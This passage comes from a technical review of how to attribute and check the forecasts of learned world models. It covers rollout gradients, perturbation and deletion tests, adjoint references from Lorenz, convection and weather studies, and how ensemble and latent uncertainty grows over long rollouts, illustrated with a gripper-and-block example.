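J_{H-1}\,J_{H-2}\cdots J_{k+1}\;
\frac{\partial s_{k+1}}{\partial a_k},
\qquad
J_t=\frac{\partial F(s_t,a_t)}{\partial s_t}
$$

Each $J_t$ is a Jacobian, a matrix of how strongly each number in the next state responds to each number in the current one. The gradient for the starting state contains all the Jacobians from $J_{H-1}$ to $J_0$, and the gradient for a pixel also includes the encoder's response to that pixel. In the gripper example, every Jacobian is 1, so a push has the same effect whenever it occurs.

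If each step shrinks a difference to 0.8 of its size, only about 1% of it is left after 20 steps. If each step enlarges it by a factor of 1.2, it grows 38-fold, and the first of 20 equal pushes gets a gradient about 32 times as large as the last. Vanishing and exploding gradients may both be correct. For example, a gradient may vanish because the block ends up in a corner whatever the push, or explode because the arm is balancing a pole.

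An exact gradient can still be of little use to an operator. Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Gradients are Not All You Need* with a simulated four-legged robot. As they adjusted the robot's controller, the result changed smoothly in short rollouts, but in longer ones it jumped up and down after tiny adjustments. Averaging over random runs smoothed the result, but the variance of the gradients still grew exponentially with the length of the rollout. A gradient on such a jagged curve describes the effect of changing a push by a tiny amount, and may have the wrong sign for a change of a centimetre.

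For long rollouts, changing the push by a realistic amount, repeating the rollout with several random draws, and comparing the averages often works better. Metz and colleagues note that estimates based only on a system's outputs can be less noisy than gradients when the dynamics are chaotic, but get worse as the number of inputs grows. The method is therefore better suited to scoring a few pushes or objects than thousands of pixels.

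Learned models can have smoother gradients than the system they imitate. *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) measured gradients for training a simulated running robot. The spread of these gradients exploded from 3 steps onwards with the true dynamics, but only from 20 steps with learned dynamics. Stable attribution scores may therefore come from a model that has smoothed away a real sensitivity, such as the effect of the gripper just touching or missing the block.

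Changing the network's design doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs* (2021) proves that gradients diverge in all popular recurrent networks if their latent states settle into chaotic motion. In *Do Transformer World Models Give Better Policy Gradients?*, Ma, Ni and colleagues (2024) show that gradients can also grow exponentially in transformers, even though transformers can look directly at any earlier step, because each predicted state becomes an input to later predictions. They propose a model that predicts every future state directly from the first state and the list of actions, so gradients don't pass through a chain of predicted states. In some chaotic tasks, this model's gradients were smoother than the simulator's. Smoother gradients help with training a policy, but an explanation based on them may understate how sensitive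 the real system is.

*Backpropagating Through Simulation* (2026) describes another common remedy, cutting off gradients after a fixed number of steps. In an explanation, everything before the cut would score exactly zero, including a push that tipped the block over.

Gradients for the starting scene can be unreliable even over one step. In *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*, Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026) took states far from a goal and moved them a tiny distance along the gradient. The model then predicted that the goal would be reached in a single step with no action. A gradient map of the scene might therefore highlight changes that produce false forecasts and that no real scene would contain. Gradients for actions behaved more reasonably in their experiments, so they built their planner mainly on those.

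According to *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025), training a model only to predict the next state doesn't ensure that its input gradients are well behaved. Training it on small adversarial changes to states and actions made planning smoother. An engineer can't use this method to explain an existing model, because retraining produces a different one.

### Where the forecast changes when the action is removed

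Attribution usually starts from one predicted number and scores many inputs. It is also possible to start from one input, the action, and map everything in the forecast that depends on it. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CAER*, do this for video models that generate frames by removing noise. They run the model once with the action and once without it, using the same noise, and measure the difference at every place and time in the video:

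$$
S=\big\lVert v_\theta(z_\tau;\,o,A)-v_\theta(z_\tau;\,o,\varnothing)\big\rVert_2
$$

Here $o$ is the starting image and any instruction, $A$ is the action sequence, and $\varnothing$ means that the model receives no action. The output $v_\theta$ is the model's estimate of how to remove noise from $z_\tau$, which is an equal mixture of the recorded future and random noise. The map typically has high values around the gripper and the object it handles. It shows where the model uses actions, while the action-shuffle test measures whether the model uses them at all.

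Fang and colleagues withheld the action in a random 10% of training examples so that the model could make sensible predictions without one. A missing action therefore means "unknown" rather than "stay still". If nearly every training video of a gripper beside a block shows a push, the model will predict a push even when the action is missing, and the map may be faint where the block moves. Comparing the push with a command to stay still would show the push's effect more clearly.

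The map also requires a recording of what happened, and the mixture $z_\tau$ already reveals part of the outcome. Fang and colleagues therefore call the map a predictive contrast, not the effect of an intervention in the strict sense. To explain a new forecast, an engineer could generate two complete rollouts from the same noise, one with the planned push and one with a still arm, and compare the frames.

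CAER is meant to improve training by giving more weight to errors in places that depend on the action. This raised a benchmark score from 57.66 to 61.79 on one set of simulated robot tasks and from 62.35 to 63.13 on another. The gain depended on the settings. On the second set, withholding the action in 15% of examples gave 61.91, worse than ordinary training. Fang and colleagues judged the maps themselves only by looking at examples.

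A model's predictions can also depend on the action for variables that the action doesn't affect. *Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) used the gradient of each predicted variable with respect to the action to identify the variables an agent controls. Roughly half of the variables it selected were distractors that had only varied with the controlled ones in the data. The gradients may have described the model correctly, but a user would have wrongly concluded from them that the agent controlled those distractors in the environment.

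### Changing one patch to see what else moves

Counterfactual world modelling applies a similar comparison to parts of an image. *Unifying (Machine) Vision via Counterfactual World Modeling* (2023) uses a network that receives one complete video frame and a few patches of the next frame, and fills in the rest. To test which parts of the image belong together, a researcher copies a patch of the block, places it slightly to the right in the next frame, and lets the network fill in the remaining patches. *Understanding Physical Dynamics with Counterfactual World Modeling* (2023) reports that moving a few patches makes the entire object move. The pixels that move therefore show what the model treats as one object.

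The same network can track a point. *Self-Supervised Learning of Motion Concepts by Optimizing Counterfactuals* (2025) describes adding a small coloured patch at that point in the first frame and predicting the next frame with and without it. The largest difference between the two predictions marks the point's predicted position. If a patch on the block moves with the gripper, the model predicts that the gripper will carry the block.

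When a patch of the image could plausibly end up in several places, a predictor that outputs one average picture may blur it. *World Modeling with Probabilistic Structure Integration* (2025) compares the probabilities that a model assigns to each part of the next frame before and after adding a tiny dot to the input, which keeps the possible locations separate.

Patches placed in the next frame are easy to misinterpret, because the network uses them as evidence about what happened. If a researcher moves only the block's shadow, the network may well move the block too, since a moving shadow usually means a moving block. This would show that the model associates the two movements, not that it has learned that shadows push blocks. Adding a patch to the first frame avoids this problem, although the network may treat a block with a bright dot on it as a different object.

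### World models with a readable causal structure

Instead of explaining a finished network, engineers can build a model whose connections are visible from the start. Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, first use recorded data to decide which inputs may affect which outputs. They connect input $u_i$ to output $v_j$ only if

$$
u_i \not\perp v_j \mid u_{-i},
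$$

which means that $u_i$ still helps to predict $v_j$ when all the other inputs are known. They then train a small network for each output that receives only the connected inputs. A variable without a connection can't influence that output, so the graph is faithful to the model in this respect by design.

These networks also weight each connection by how much it matters under a given action. To explain an action, Yu and colleagues simulate several steps, drop the weak connections, and keep the paths that lead to a reward. For a simulated moon lander, the chain runs from the engines to the lander's velocities, then to its angle and its distance from the target. In a task from the game StarCraft II, the chain shows that the agent builds supply depots because they allow it to build barracks, which produce marines, and marines earn the reward.

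In a test environment with known causes and misleading correlations, the method identified 99.3% of the dependencies correctly, compared with 90.0% for a version that used only the weights. Policies trained with the causal model performed about as well as those trained with ordinary dense models.

The graph can still be wrong about the environment. In StarCraft, it contained no connection from the number of workers to the amount of money, although more workers collect more money. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the agent had rarely tried to build more workers. The test may also miss inputs that carry the same information. For example, while a gripper holds a block, knowing the position of either one makes the other's position almost redundant, so the method might drop both.

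The method is hard to apply to robots with cameras mainly because it needs a list of meaningful variables. Yu and colleagues reduced hundreds of StarCraft variables to six by hand. For the arm, someone would first have to extract the positions of the block and gripper from the images, and errors in that step would not appear in the graph.

### Saliency maps of policies

Most published saliency maps for agents explain actions, not forecasts. In *R2-Dreamer*, Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026) hide parts of an image and measure how the policy responds. The agent controls a two-jointed arm that must reach a very small target. The map for R2-Dreamer, a version of DreamerV3 without a decoder, is concentrated on the target, while the maps for other agents are more spread out.

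This map doesn't show what the world model uses to predict the arm's motion. The target has no physical effect on the arm, so if the actions are fixed, the target should score near zero in a map of a good model's forecast of the arm's position. It should score high in a map of the reward forecast, because the reward depends on reaching the target. All three maps could be correct for the same agent and image.

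*STAR* (2026) uses gradients for a similar purpose and finds that a robot policy's actions often depend only weakly on the object it is supposed to handle. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by whether they explain a policy, a sequence of interactions or a single action. It has no category for explaining a world model's forecast.

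The distinction between explaining an action and explaining a forecast matters even when one network produces both. *Making Future-Predictive Representations Actionable* (2026) compared the gradients of the two training objectives in such a network. The gradients shared directions in the early layers but were nearly separate in the deep ones. A map of what drives the action may therefore be a poor guide to what drives the forecast.

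Explaining why a task succeeds or fails involves both the policy and the environment. Kim and Park replace one type of input, such as the wrist camera, during one phase of a task and let the robot policy continue in the simulator. They calculate Shapley values for the effect on success, using 128 random orders. The most important type of input differed between phases in 25 of 30 tasks. A world model could replace the simulator when repeating the task is unsafe, but the scores would then also depend on how well the model predicts the consequences of the policy's mistakes.

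## Testing whether an attribution is correct

Suppose an attribution map indicates that a forecast of a block falling off the table depends mostly on the block's shadow. The map may be wrong, and the forecast may depend on the gripper instead. Or the map may be right and the model wrong, since the shadow has no effect on whether the block falls. An engineer can check the map by changing the model's inputs and seeing whether the forecast changes as the map indicates. If it doesn't, they would change the attribution method. They can then compare the model's response with the environment's response to the same changes, and retrain the model if the two differ.

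### Changing an input and rerunning the model

A gradient predicts the effect of a small change in the input, so the simplest check is to make the change and run the model again:

$$
f(x+\delta) - f(x) \;\approx\; \nabla f(x)\cdot\delta
$$

Here $\delta$ is the change and $\nabla f(x)$ contains the gradient for every input. In the earlier example, with a closed gripper and two pushes of 0.2, the model predicts a movement of 0.4. If the grip loosens from 1 to 0.9 and both pushes grow by 0.1, the gradients predict that the block will move 0.16 further. Rerunning the model gives 0.14, because the gradient estimate leaves out the interaction between grip and push. With changes a tenth of that size, the two results nearly match. A mismatch that remains for tiny changes suggests a mistake in the calculation, while one that appears only for large changes means that the gradient is correct but accurate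 only over a short range.

This check is useful for models that generate their output by removing noise in many steps, because computing their gradients takes a special procedure. In *Sensitivity Analysis for Climate Science with Generative Flow Models*, Dobra, Pidstrigach and colleagues (2025) developed such a procedure for cBottle, a model that generates a state of the atmosphere from sea surface temperatures, the date and the time of day. They kept the random noise fixed and compared predicted with actual changes in the sunlight reflected from a small area of the North Atlantic. The typical discrepancy was 0.76 watts per square metre.

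Dobra and colleagues then mapped how the Earth's net radiation responds to sea temperature in each place. The gradients again predicted cBottle's own output well, with a typical discrepancy of 0.465 watts per square metre. But in the Pacific, the sensitivity was 10 to 100 times as large as in earlier physics-based modelling. They suspect that cBottle relies heavily on the date, which varies together with sea temperature.

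The check may also have been too easy to pass, because it used recorded changes in sea temperature, and neighbouring patches of ocean mostly warm and cool together. If the gradient were +100 at one point and −99 at the next, their effects would nearly cancel and the check would barely detect them. Changing the temperature of one region at a time would test each part of the map separately.

### Deletion and insertion tests

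Attribution scores for whole objects or image patches usually describe large changes, so engineers test their ranking instead. In a deletion test, they replace inputs with their baseline values one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, and rerun the model after each replacement. If the ranking is good, the forecast changes quickly. An insertion test starts from the baseline and restores the real inputs in the same order. The results of either test need to be compared with those from random rankings.

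Deletion and insertion tests can disagree. In the gripper example, deleting the gripper first lowers the forecast from 0.4 to 0, while deleting a push first lowers it only to 0.2, so a deletion test gives a better score to a ranking that puts the gripper first. An insertion test gives the same score whether the gripper is ranked first or second. Restoring the gripper and then the two pushes gives forecasts of 0, 0.2 and 0.4, and so does restoring one push, then the gripper, then the other push, because neither the grip nor a push moves the block on its own.

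The effects of two inputs on a forecast can also cancel out, which rarely happens when the output is a confidence score for an object in a photograph. If one push moves the block left and another moves it equally far right, deleting one push changes the forecast, but deleting both restores it. Deleting inputs one at a time avoids this problem, but occlusion then gets a perfect result by definition, because its scores are the changes in the forecast when each input is deleted alone.

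Unrealistic inputs cause the most serious distortion in these tests, and they affect occlusion too. If an engineer paints out the block and leaves its shadow, the forecast may change a lot only because the model handles strange images badly. Higgs and colleagues make the same point about weather, where physical balance ties wind, pressure and temperature together, and they suggest changing coherent groups of variables at once. For the robot, such a group would be the block, its shadow and its reflection.

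Real values can also serve as replacements. In *Forecast Error Diagnostics in Neural Weather Models*, Perkan, Zaplotnik and Skok (2025) ran a learned weather model and, at every step, replaced its predictions in one region with the weather that really occurred, blending the two at the edges. The inputs therefore stayed close to real weather. Forecasts for the middle latitudes improved substantially when they corrected the stratosphere or the lowest layer of the atmosphere, but hardly at all when they corrected the tropics. The tropics also had negligible influence according to the gradients of the forecast error. This agreement supports the gradients as a description of the model's errors.

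Another common test requires that a tiny change in the input leave the explanation almost unchanged. Higgs and colleagues warn against using this test near tipping points. If a block is balanced on the table's edge, moving it a millimetre can make it fall, so a correct explanation should change too.

### An early warning from game-playing agents

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, avoided unrealistic images by changing a game's state and using the game itself to render the new screen. They studied agents' policies rather than world models. They first collected 46 claims about agents' behaviour that other researchers had based on saliency maps. Only three of the claims had any further experimental support.

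In Breakout, saliency maps highlight the gap that an agent has opened in the wall of bricks, so people inferred that the agent aims for it. To test this, Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks sideways. The gap became less salient on the left and more salient on the right, and moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern. In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was highly salient. Changing the score made agents play worse by varying amounts, but its saliency changed over time in nearly the same way as before. There was almost no support in the data for a third idea, that enemies become more salient as they approach the player.

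These experiments count against people's interpretations of the saliency maps, but don't prove that the maps misdescribed the networks. The Breakout agent may really respond more strongly to gaps on the right. In Amidar, the map correctly marked the score as important, although it didn't show how the agent used it. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are good for suggesting hypotheses, which then need to be tested with experiments. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) follow this advice in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They add up the saliency for each object, repeat the analysis with several methods, and test how the agent behaves when the screen changes.

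### Computing true sensitivities from known equations

Checking a model against its environment requires the environment's own sensitivities. When the governing equations are known, an adjoint model can calculate them. Suppose a sliding block has position $p$ and speed $v$, and loses half its speed at each step:

$$
p_{t+1} = p_t + v_t, \qquad v_{t+1} = 0.5\,v_t
$$

To find how the position after three steps depends on the start, the adjoint works backwards. Let $\lambda_t$ be the list of sensitivities of the final position to the state at step $t$, and $J_t$ the Jacobian of one step. Then

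$$
\lambda_t = J_t^{\top}\lambda_{t+1}.
$$

The sensitivities to position and speed are (1, 0) at the end, (1, 1) one step earlier, (1, 1.5) two steps earlier and (1, 1.75) at the start. One extra unit of starting speed therefore moves the block 1.75 units further, which is the sum of 1, 0.5 and 0.25.

An adjoint model applies the same chain rule used for gradients through a rollout, but to the physical equations instead of the network. One backward pass computes the gradient for every number in the starting state, whereas changing them one by one would take a separate simulation for each. *What Is an Adjoint Model?* (Errico, 1997) describes sensitivity analysis as the adjoint's principal application.

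Accurate forecasts don't guarantee correct sensitivities. Suppose that in every training recording of the block, the starting speed happens to equal the starting position. The true final position is $p_0 + 1.75\,v_0$, but a network that ignores speed and predicts $2.75\,p_0$ is right on all of them. Its sensitivities to position and speed are 2.75 and 0 instead of 1 and 1.75. Test recordings with the same coincidence would not reveal the error.

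The best evidence on whether an attribution is correct comes from fluids and weather, because physicists have equations for them and forecasters have long experience with adjoints. Networks trained to imitate fluids and weather are learned dynamics models that make rollouts in the usual way, but most take no actions, so the evidence concerns attributions to the starting state. Fluids also change smoothly, unlike contact between a gripper and a block, which starts and stops abruptly.

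### A small chaotic system

The Lorenz system has only three variables:

$$
\frac{dx}{dt}=10(y-x),\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=x(28-z)-y,\qquad \frac{dz}{dt}=xy-\tfrac{8}{3}z
$$

The system's state circles within one of two lobes and occasionally crosses to the other. Higgs and colleagues trained a small network to predict the state 0.25 time units ahead, and it reached an $R^2$ of 0.9999 on test data. They explained the network's forecasts with seven attribution methods and built a reference for each family of methods, using the same formula but taking the derivatives from the system's equations.

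| Attribution methods | Reference from the equations |
|---|---|
| Gradient | The true derivative |
| Input times gradient; layer-wise relevance propagation | The true derivative times the input |
| Integrated gradients; Shapley values | The true derivative averaged along the path from the baseline, times the change in the input |

Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the prediction back through the network and divides it at each layer among the neurons that contributed. Higgs and colleagues tested three versions.

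Compared with the reference for their own family, methods gave the correct sign in 90–100% of cases, and the sizes of their scores correlated with the true ones at 0.86–0.99. Against another family's reference, sign agreement fell to 65–76%, and the correlations fell to 0.19–0.33. An attribution can therefore look badly wrong just because it was compared with a reference for a different question. The 0.86–0.99 range excludes a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that keeps only positive contributions, which matched its family's reference less well, probably because opposing effects matter in a forecast.

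The averages don't show how much results differed between regions. Forecasts were worst in the corridor between the lobes, because a tiny difference there decides which lobe the state enters. Yet this is also where explanations matched the physics best. Higgs and colleagues compared both errors with the ratio between the strongest and weakest amplification of a small change. As the ratio rose, forecast error rose slightly (rank correlation 0.23), while explanation error fell for six of the seven methods (−0.46 to −0.80).

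Their explanation is that errors hardly grow within the lobes, so a network can learn the wrong sensitivities there and still forecast well. The same applies to the block that ends up in a corner however it is pushed. The measure may also account for part of the pattern. Explanation error here depends only on direction, so where one direction dominates, a network that gets it right will score well even if it gets the others wrong.

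### Four models of convection

In *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on a much larger system, a fluid heated from below and cooled from above. They trained four network architectures on the same 50 simulated runs and tested them on 20 others. They measured how sensitive the average temperature of a small region after 20 steps was to the temperature and velocity everywhere at earlier steps. An adjoint of the same simulator provided the true sensitivities, so differences between simulators could not affect the comparison.

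Let $g$ be the true sensitivities and $\hat g$ the network's. Chen and colleagues used two measures:

$$
\text{similarity} = \frac{\hat g\cdot g}{\lVert\hat g\rVert\,\lVert g\rVert},
\qquad
\text{relative error} = \frac{\lVert\hat g-g\rVert}{\lVert g\rVert}
$$

Similarity is 1 when the patterns match and 0 when they are unrelated, whatever their overall size.

| Architecture | Rank by forecast accuracy | Mean similarity | Mean relative error |
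|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | about 0.8 | about 0.6 |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | about 0.3 | about 2 |
| AFNO | 3 | about 0.5 | about 1.4 |
| FNO | 4 | about 0.3 | about 2 |

All four architectures forecast well, with an average error below about 0.12 of the size of the true state over 100 steps. But the sensitivities of three of them had a relative error above 1, which is worse than that of a map with zero everywhere.

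The best forecaster also had the best sensitivities, so the two are related to some degree, but the second-best forecaster, Swin Transformer, was among the worst on sensitivity. In one example, the true sensitivity map showed a continuous band of fluid that would later flow into the target region. Swin Transformer's map had scattered patches of opposite signs and exaggerated values near the target, so someone using it to find the cause of a warm spot would look in the wrong place.

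Chen and colleagues also changed the starting states slightly and ran the networks again. Each network's gradients closely predicted its own response, so the maps described the networks correctly, but the networks responded differently from the fluid. An engineer who estimates forecast uncertainty by running such a network from many slightly different starting states will therefore get the wrong spread of outcomes.

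They suggest that some architectures better preserve the paths along which disturbances travel, but they haven't tested this. The networks may also differ in size and in how easily they train.

### El Niño, where no reference exists

Many systems have no trusted adjoint. Chen and colleagues give the example of El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. They examined CTEFNet, a network that uses 12 months of ocean and atmosphere data to predict an index of Pacific sea temperature for the next 24 months. They averaged its gradients over 11 El Niño events and applied three indirect checks.

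To see whether the pattern was consistent across events, the researchers kept only locations where the average differed significantly from zero, and repeated the analysis without each event in turn. The main pattern remained even without the strongest events. They then changed sea temperature and wind in three regions, using patterns that had actually occurred, and found that CTEFNet responded much as its gradients predicted. Finally, they compared the pattern with what climate scientists already know. From about nine months ahead, the forecast depended on warm water in the eastern Pacific, westerly winds over the tropical Pacific and cool water in the North Atlantic, all of which were already linked to El Niño.

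The first two checks concern only CTEFNet, so they can't reveal that it is wrong about the climate. A learned false shortcut would show up consistently across events, and Swin Transformer's gradients passed the same kind of perturbation check while misrepresenting the fluid. Only the comparison with existing knowledge can reveal such an error, but experts can often find a plausible reason for a pattern after seeing it, so writing down the expected pattern beforehand would make this check stricter. Chen and colleagues describe the result as consistent with known dynamics, not as direct validation.

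### Gradients of full weather models

For global weather models, the reference for checking an attribution is usually another model, which has errors of its own. Tian, Holdaway and Kleist (2024), in *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation*, studied the gradients of GraphCast, a learned weather model from Google DeepMind, and of NeuralGCM, which combines learned parts with physical equations. Higgs and colleagues report that, in the group's later comparison with a physics-based model, GraphCast's gradients were numerically exact but lacked the expected upstream structure and overstated the influence of moisture about tenfold. Higgs and colleagues also describe a more favourable case, the storm Xynthia, where a learned model and a physical adjoint both traced the storm's strength to the same narrow band of moist air.

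Another test is to run the perturbation in a second model. In *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone*, Pu, Mu and colleagues (2026) used the gradients of the learned model FuXi to search for the small change in the starting weather that would most alter a five-day cyclone forecast. They then put the same changes into WRF, a physics-based model. Across 12 cyclones, these changes grew faster than random ones in both models. The search had therefore found real sensitivities, although other changes might grow faster still in WRF. The test also left out moisture, for which GraphCast's gradients were poor.

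### Correcting the data or the model's bias

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, used GraphCast's gradients to ask which changes to the starting weather would have prevented a forecast's errors. They began with ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, ran a forecast, and adjusted the starting state $x$ repeatedly to reduce the error $\mathcal{L}$:

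$$
x_{i+1} = x_i - \eta\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_i}
$$

Here $i$ counts the adjustments and $\eta$ sets their size. In practice they used a refined version of this rule. They fitted two days of weather first and then gradually longer periods, because gradient-based optimization is hard over long rollouts. The method needs data on the later weather, so it can't yet improve live forecasts.

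Over 732 starting times in 2020, the adjustments cut the squared error at ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% every time. In a subset of 61 forecasts, some skill remained after 30 days, about twice the usual estimate of how far ahead weather is predictable.

The adjustments might have corrected errors in ERA5 or cancelled GraphCast's own errors. To test which, Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting states to another learned model, Pangu-Weather. The adjustments reduced the error in four-day forecasts by 62% in GraphCast but only 21% in Pangu-Weather. Their earlier study of a single heatwave had found similar gains in both models, so that case was misleading. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Pangu-Weather, which accepts only part of the adjusted data and needs it converted to a finer grid.

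Some of the adjustments seem to correct the data. On average, the adjustments strengthened the circulation of air between the tropics and subtropics, and weather-balloon measurements suggest that ERA5 underestimates part of this flow. But applying the average adjustment alone to every forecast reduced the error by only 1% to 2%, so nearly all of the improvement came from changes specific to each date.

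In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) adjusted GraphCast's weights for each forecast and left the starting weather unchanged. Over ten days and 36 starting dates, this cut the error by 76%. Adjusting only the starting weather cut it by 79%, and adjusting both cut it by 80%. We therefore can't tell from a better forecast whether the data or the model was at fault, because changing either one can compensate for errors in the other.

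They separated the two partly by accepting a change to the starting weather only if it improved both models' forecasts. Otherwise, only GraphCast's weights could change. The table shows how much the error fell for a standard measure of pressure patterns about five kilometres up.

| Starting states tested in | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| GraphCast, original weights | 79% | 31% |
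| Pangu-Weather | 14% | 21% |

With both the rule and the adjusted weights, GraphCast's reduction was 75%, so much of the original gain probably came from cancelling GraphCast's own errors. The rule may also have blocked some real corrections, since the search often stalled once Pangu-Weather stopped improving. It also can't catch errors that both models share, for instance because both were trained on ERA5.

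With the original starting weather, the adjusted weights improved forecasts by 7% on the first day but worsened them by 9% on the fifth, so they are not a general fix either. Vonich and Hakim had interpreted the 30-day forecasts as evidence that weather is predictable for longer than scientists thought. They now doubt that interpretation, because some of the forecasts' skill may be due to overfitting.

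### Applying the tests to a robot

The same ambiguity could arise with a robot. Suppose an engineer adjusts the block's estimated starting position until the forecast matches where the block stopped. If the model assumes too little friction, the estimate will move back to compensate. Measuring the block's actual starting position would reveal the error.

None of the studies above compares a robot or game world model with true sensitivities, but a simulator makes the comparison possible. An engineer can move the simulated block by a few millimetres, repeat the same pushes, and record how far its final position shifts. They then give the world model an image of the new starting scene and compare the shift it predicts with the recorded one. Changing a push instead of the starting position tests sensitivity to actions, which the weather studies leave out. The engineer should try changes of several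 sizes, because near the edge of a block one millimetre can decide whether the gripper touches it. The test should also include scenes the model forecasts well, because in the Lorenz system the model's sensitivities were least accurate where its forecasts were good.

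## Estimating uncertainty over many forecast steps

A world model's own errors grow or shrink during a rollout in much the same way as small differences in the starting state. Suppose the block's position is a single number and each step multiplies any existing error by 1.1. The model also makes a new error $\varepsilon_t$ at every step, so the total error $e_t$ develops as

$$
e_{t+1} = 1.1\,e_t + \varepsilon_t, \qquad e_0 = 0.
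$$

An error that arises $k$ steps before the end grows by a factor of $1.1^k$, and the total after $H$ steps is the sum of these contributions:

$$
e_H = \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} 1.1^k\,\varepsilon_{H-1-k}
$$

Suppose the new errors average zero, have a standard deviation of 0.1, and are independent of one another. Some of them cancel out, and their variances add up:

$$
\mathrm{SD}(e_H) = 0.1\,\sqrt{\sum_{k=0}^{H-1} 1.1^{2k}} = 0.1\,\sqrt{\frac{1.21^H-1}{0.21}}
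$$

After 20 steps, the standard deviation is about 1.45. Now suppose the model instead puts the block 0.1 too far to the right at every step. Nothing cancels out, and the error is

$$
e_H = 0.1\sum_{k=0}^{H-1} 1.1^k = 0.1 \times \frac{1.1^H-1}{0.1},
$$

which is about 5.7 after 20 steps.

Both models have a typical error of 0.1 after one step, so a test of one-step accuracy would rate them about equally, although one ends up roughly four times further off. Averaging the signed errors would reveal the bias, but only if it points the same way in every scene. The multiplier matters just as much:

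| Each step multiplies existing errors by | Independent errors, standard deviation after 20 steps | Constant bias, error after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| 1.0 | 0.45 | 2.0 |
| 1.1 | 1.45 | 5.7 |

Forecast errors for a real system don't grow forever, because joints have limits and a walking robot repeats its movements. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Joyjeet Singh, 2026) measures how errors grow in world models of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The models predict 45 numbers, such as joint positions and velocities, 50 times a second. One version learned to predict each next state from true states, and another learned from its own eight-step rollouts. The table gives their errors on two unseen recordings, relative to how much the 45 numbers normally vary. Each figure pools all the steps up to the horizon shown.

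| Forecast steps | Trained on true states | Trained on its own rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 1.04 | 0.49 |
| 368 | 3.79 | 0.54 |

The version with the smaller one-step error was seven times worse over 368 steps, and far worse than predicting the average state every time, which scores 0.94. The other version's errors levelled off. These figures come from only four rollouts, but Singh repeated the comparison using each of ten recordings once as unseen data, and training on rollouts gave better predictions over 368 steps on all ten.

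### What each estimator measures

A network can predict its own error by outputting a standard deviation $\sigma$ alongside its prediction $\mu$. Engineers usually train such a network with the Gaussian negative log-likelihood. Leaving out a constant, the penalty for a true outcome $y$ is

$$
\ln\sigma + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.
$$

The first term penalises a $\sigma$ that is too large for the error, and the second penalises one that is too small. The average penalty is lowest when $\sigma^2$ equals the average squared error. On a rough table, the network therefore learns a $\sigma$ that reflects how far from the predicted spot the block usually stops. This is mostly aleatoric uncertainty, although $\sigma$ also covers any error that the network keeps making on its training data. $\sigma$ describes only a single step, and it may be far off for blocks unlike those in the training data.

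In a model with a stochastic latent state, such as DreamerV3, each random draw feeds into the next step. The spread between repeated rollouts therefore carries forward over the whole horizon without a separate formula. Like inter-seed variance, this spread comes from one set of weights, so it leaves out epistemic uncertainty.

An ensemble estimates epistemic uncertainty from the disagreement between $B$ models, or between $B$ output heads of one model. If member $b$ predicts $\mu_t^b$ for step $t$, the ensemble's prediction $m_t$ and spread $u_t$ are

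$$
m_t = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\mu_t^b,
\qquad
u_t = \sqrt{\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\big(\mu_t^b-m_t\big)^2}.
$$

Ensemble members tend to disagree more where they had less training data. The spread of their predictions does not include randomness in the environment or any error that all the members share.

Engineers can combine these estimators, but low disagreement in a latent space may be misleading. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) trained ensembles of five predictors on the latent states of Dreamer-style models in four simulated control tasks. Disagreement among the predictors captured uncertainty about single steps, but didn't reliably reflect the error that built up over long rollouts. When a rollout started from an unfamiliar state, it tended to drift towards latent states that were common in training. The five predictors made similar predictions for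 those states, so disagreement fell even though the imagined robot was still far from where the robot would actually have been.

In terms of the block, the model's dynamics shrink differences that the real dynamics preserve or enlarge. Rolling the model forward many times wouldn't reveal the problem, because every rollout would drift the same way. Berger and colleagues also found that the model overestimated rewards when the familiar states earned high rewards. For comparison, they examined an ensemble that predicts a simulated running robot's joint measurements directly. Its rollouts became unstable from unfamiliar states and its members continued to disagree strongly, which makes the failure much easier to notice.

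The evidence for the drift itself is partly visual. Berger and colleagues projected the latent states onto two dimensions and drew the rollouts with the lowest and highest uncertainty. They call the result an observation rather than a definitive finding. Still, if uncertainty falls late in a rollout that began in an unfamiliar state, an operator shouldn't assume the forecast has recovered.

### One shared rollout or one for each member

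After the first step, an ensemble has several predictions, and the engineer has to decide what to use as input for the next step. The engineer can give every member the ensemble mean or let each member continue from its own prediction.

Suppose the block's true position grows by a factor of 1.1 per step, and five ensemble members predict this correctly except for constant biases of 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2. After one step, the ensemble mean is off by 0.1 and the spread is 0.07.

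If all five ensemble members receive the mean prediction as input at each step, they start from the same position, so their predictions differ only by the biases they add in that step. The spread stays at 0.07 however long the rollout is. If each member instead continues from its own prediction, its bias accumulates, and after 20 steps the members' errors range from 0 to 11.5.

| Forecast steps | Error of the ensemble mean | Spread, shared mean | Spread, separate rollouts |
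|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
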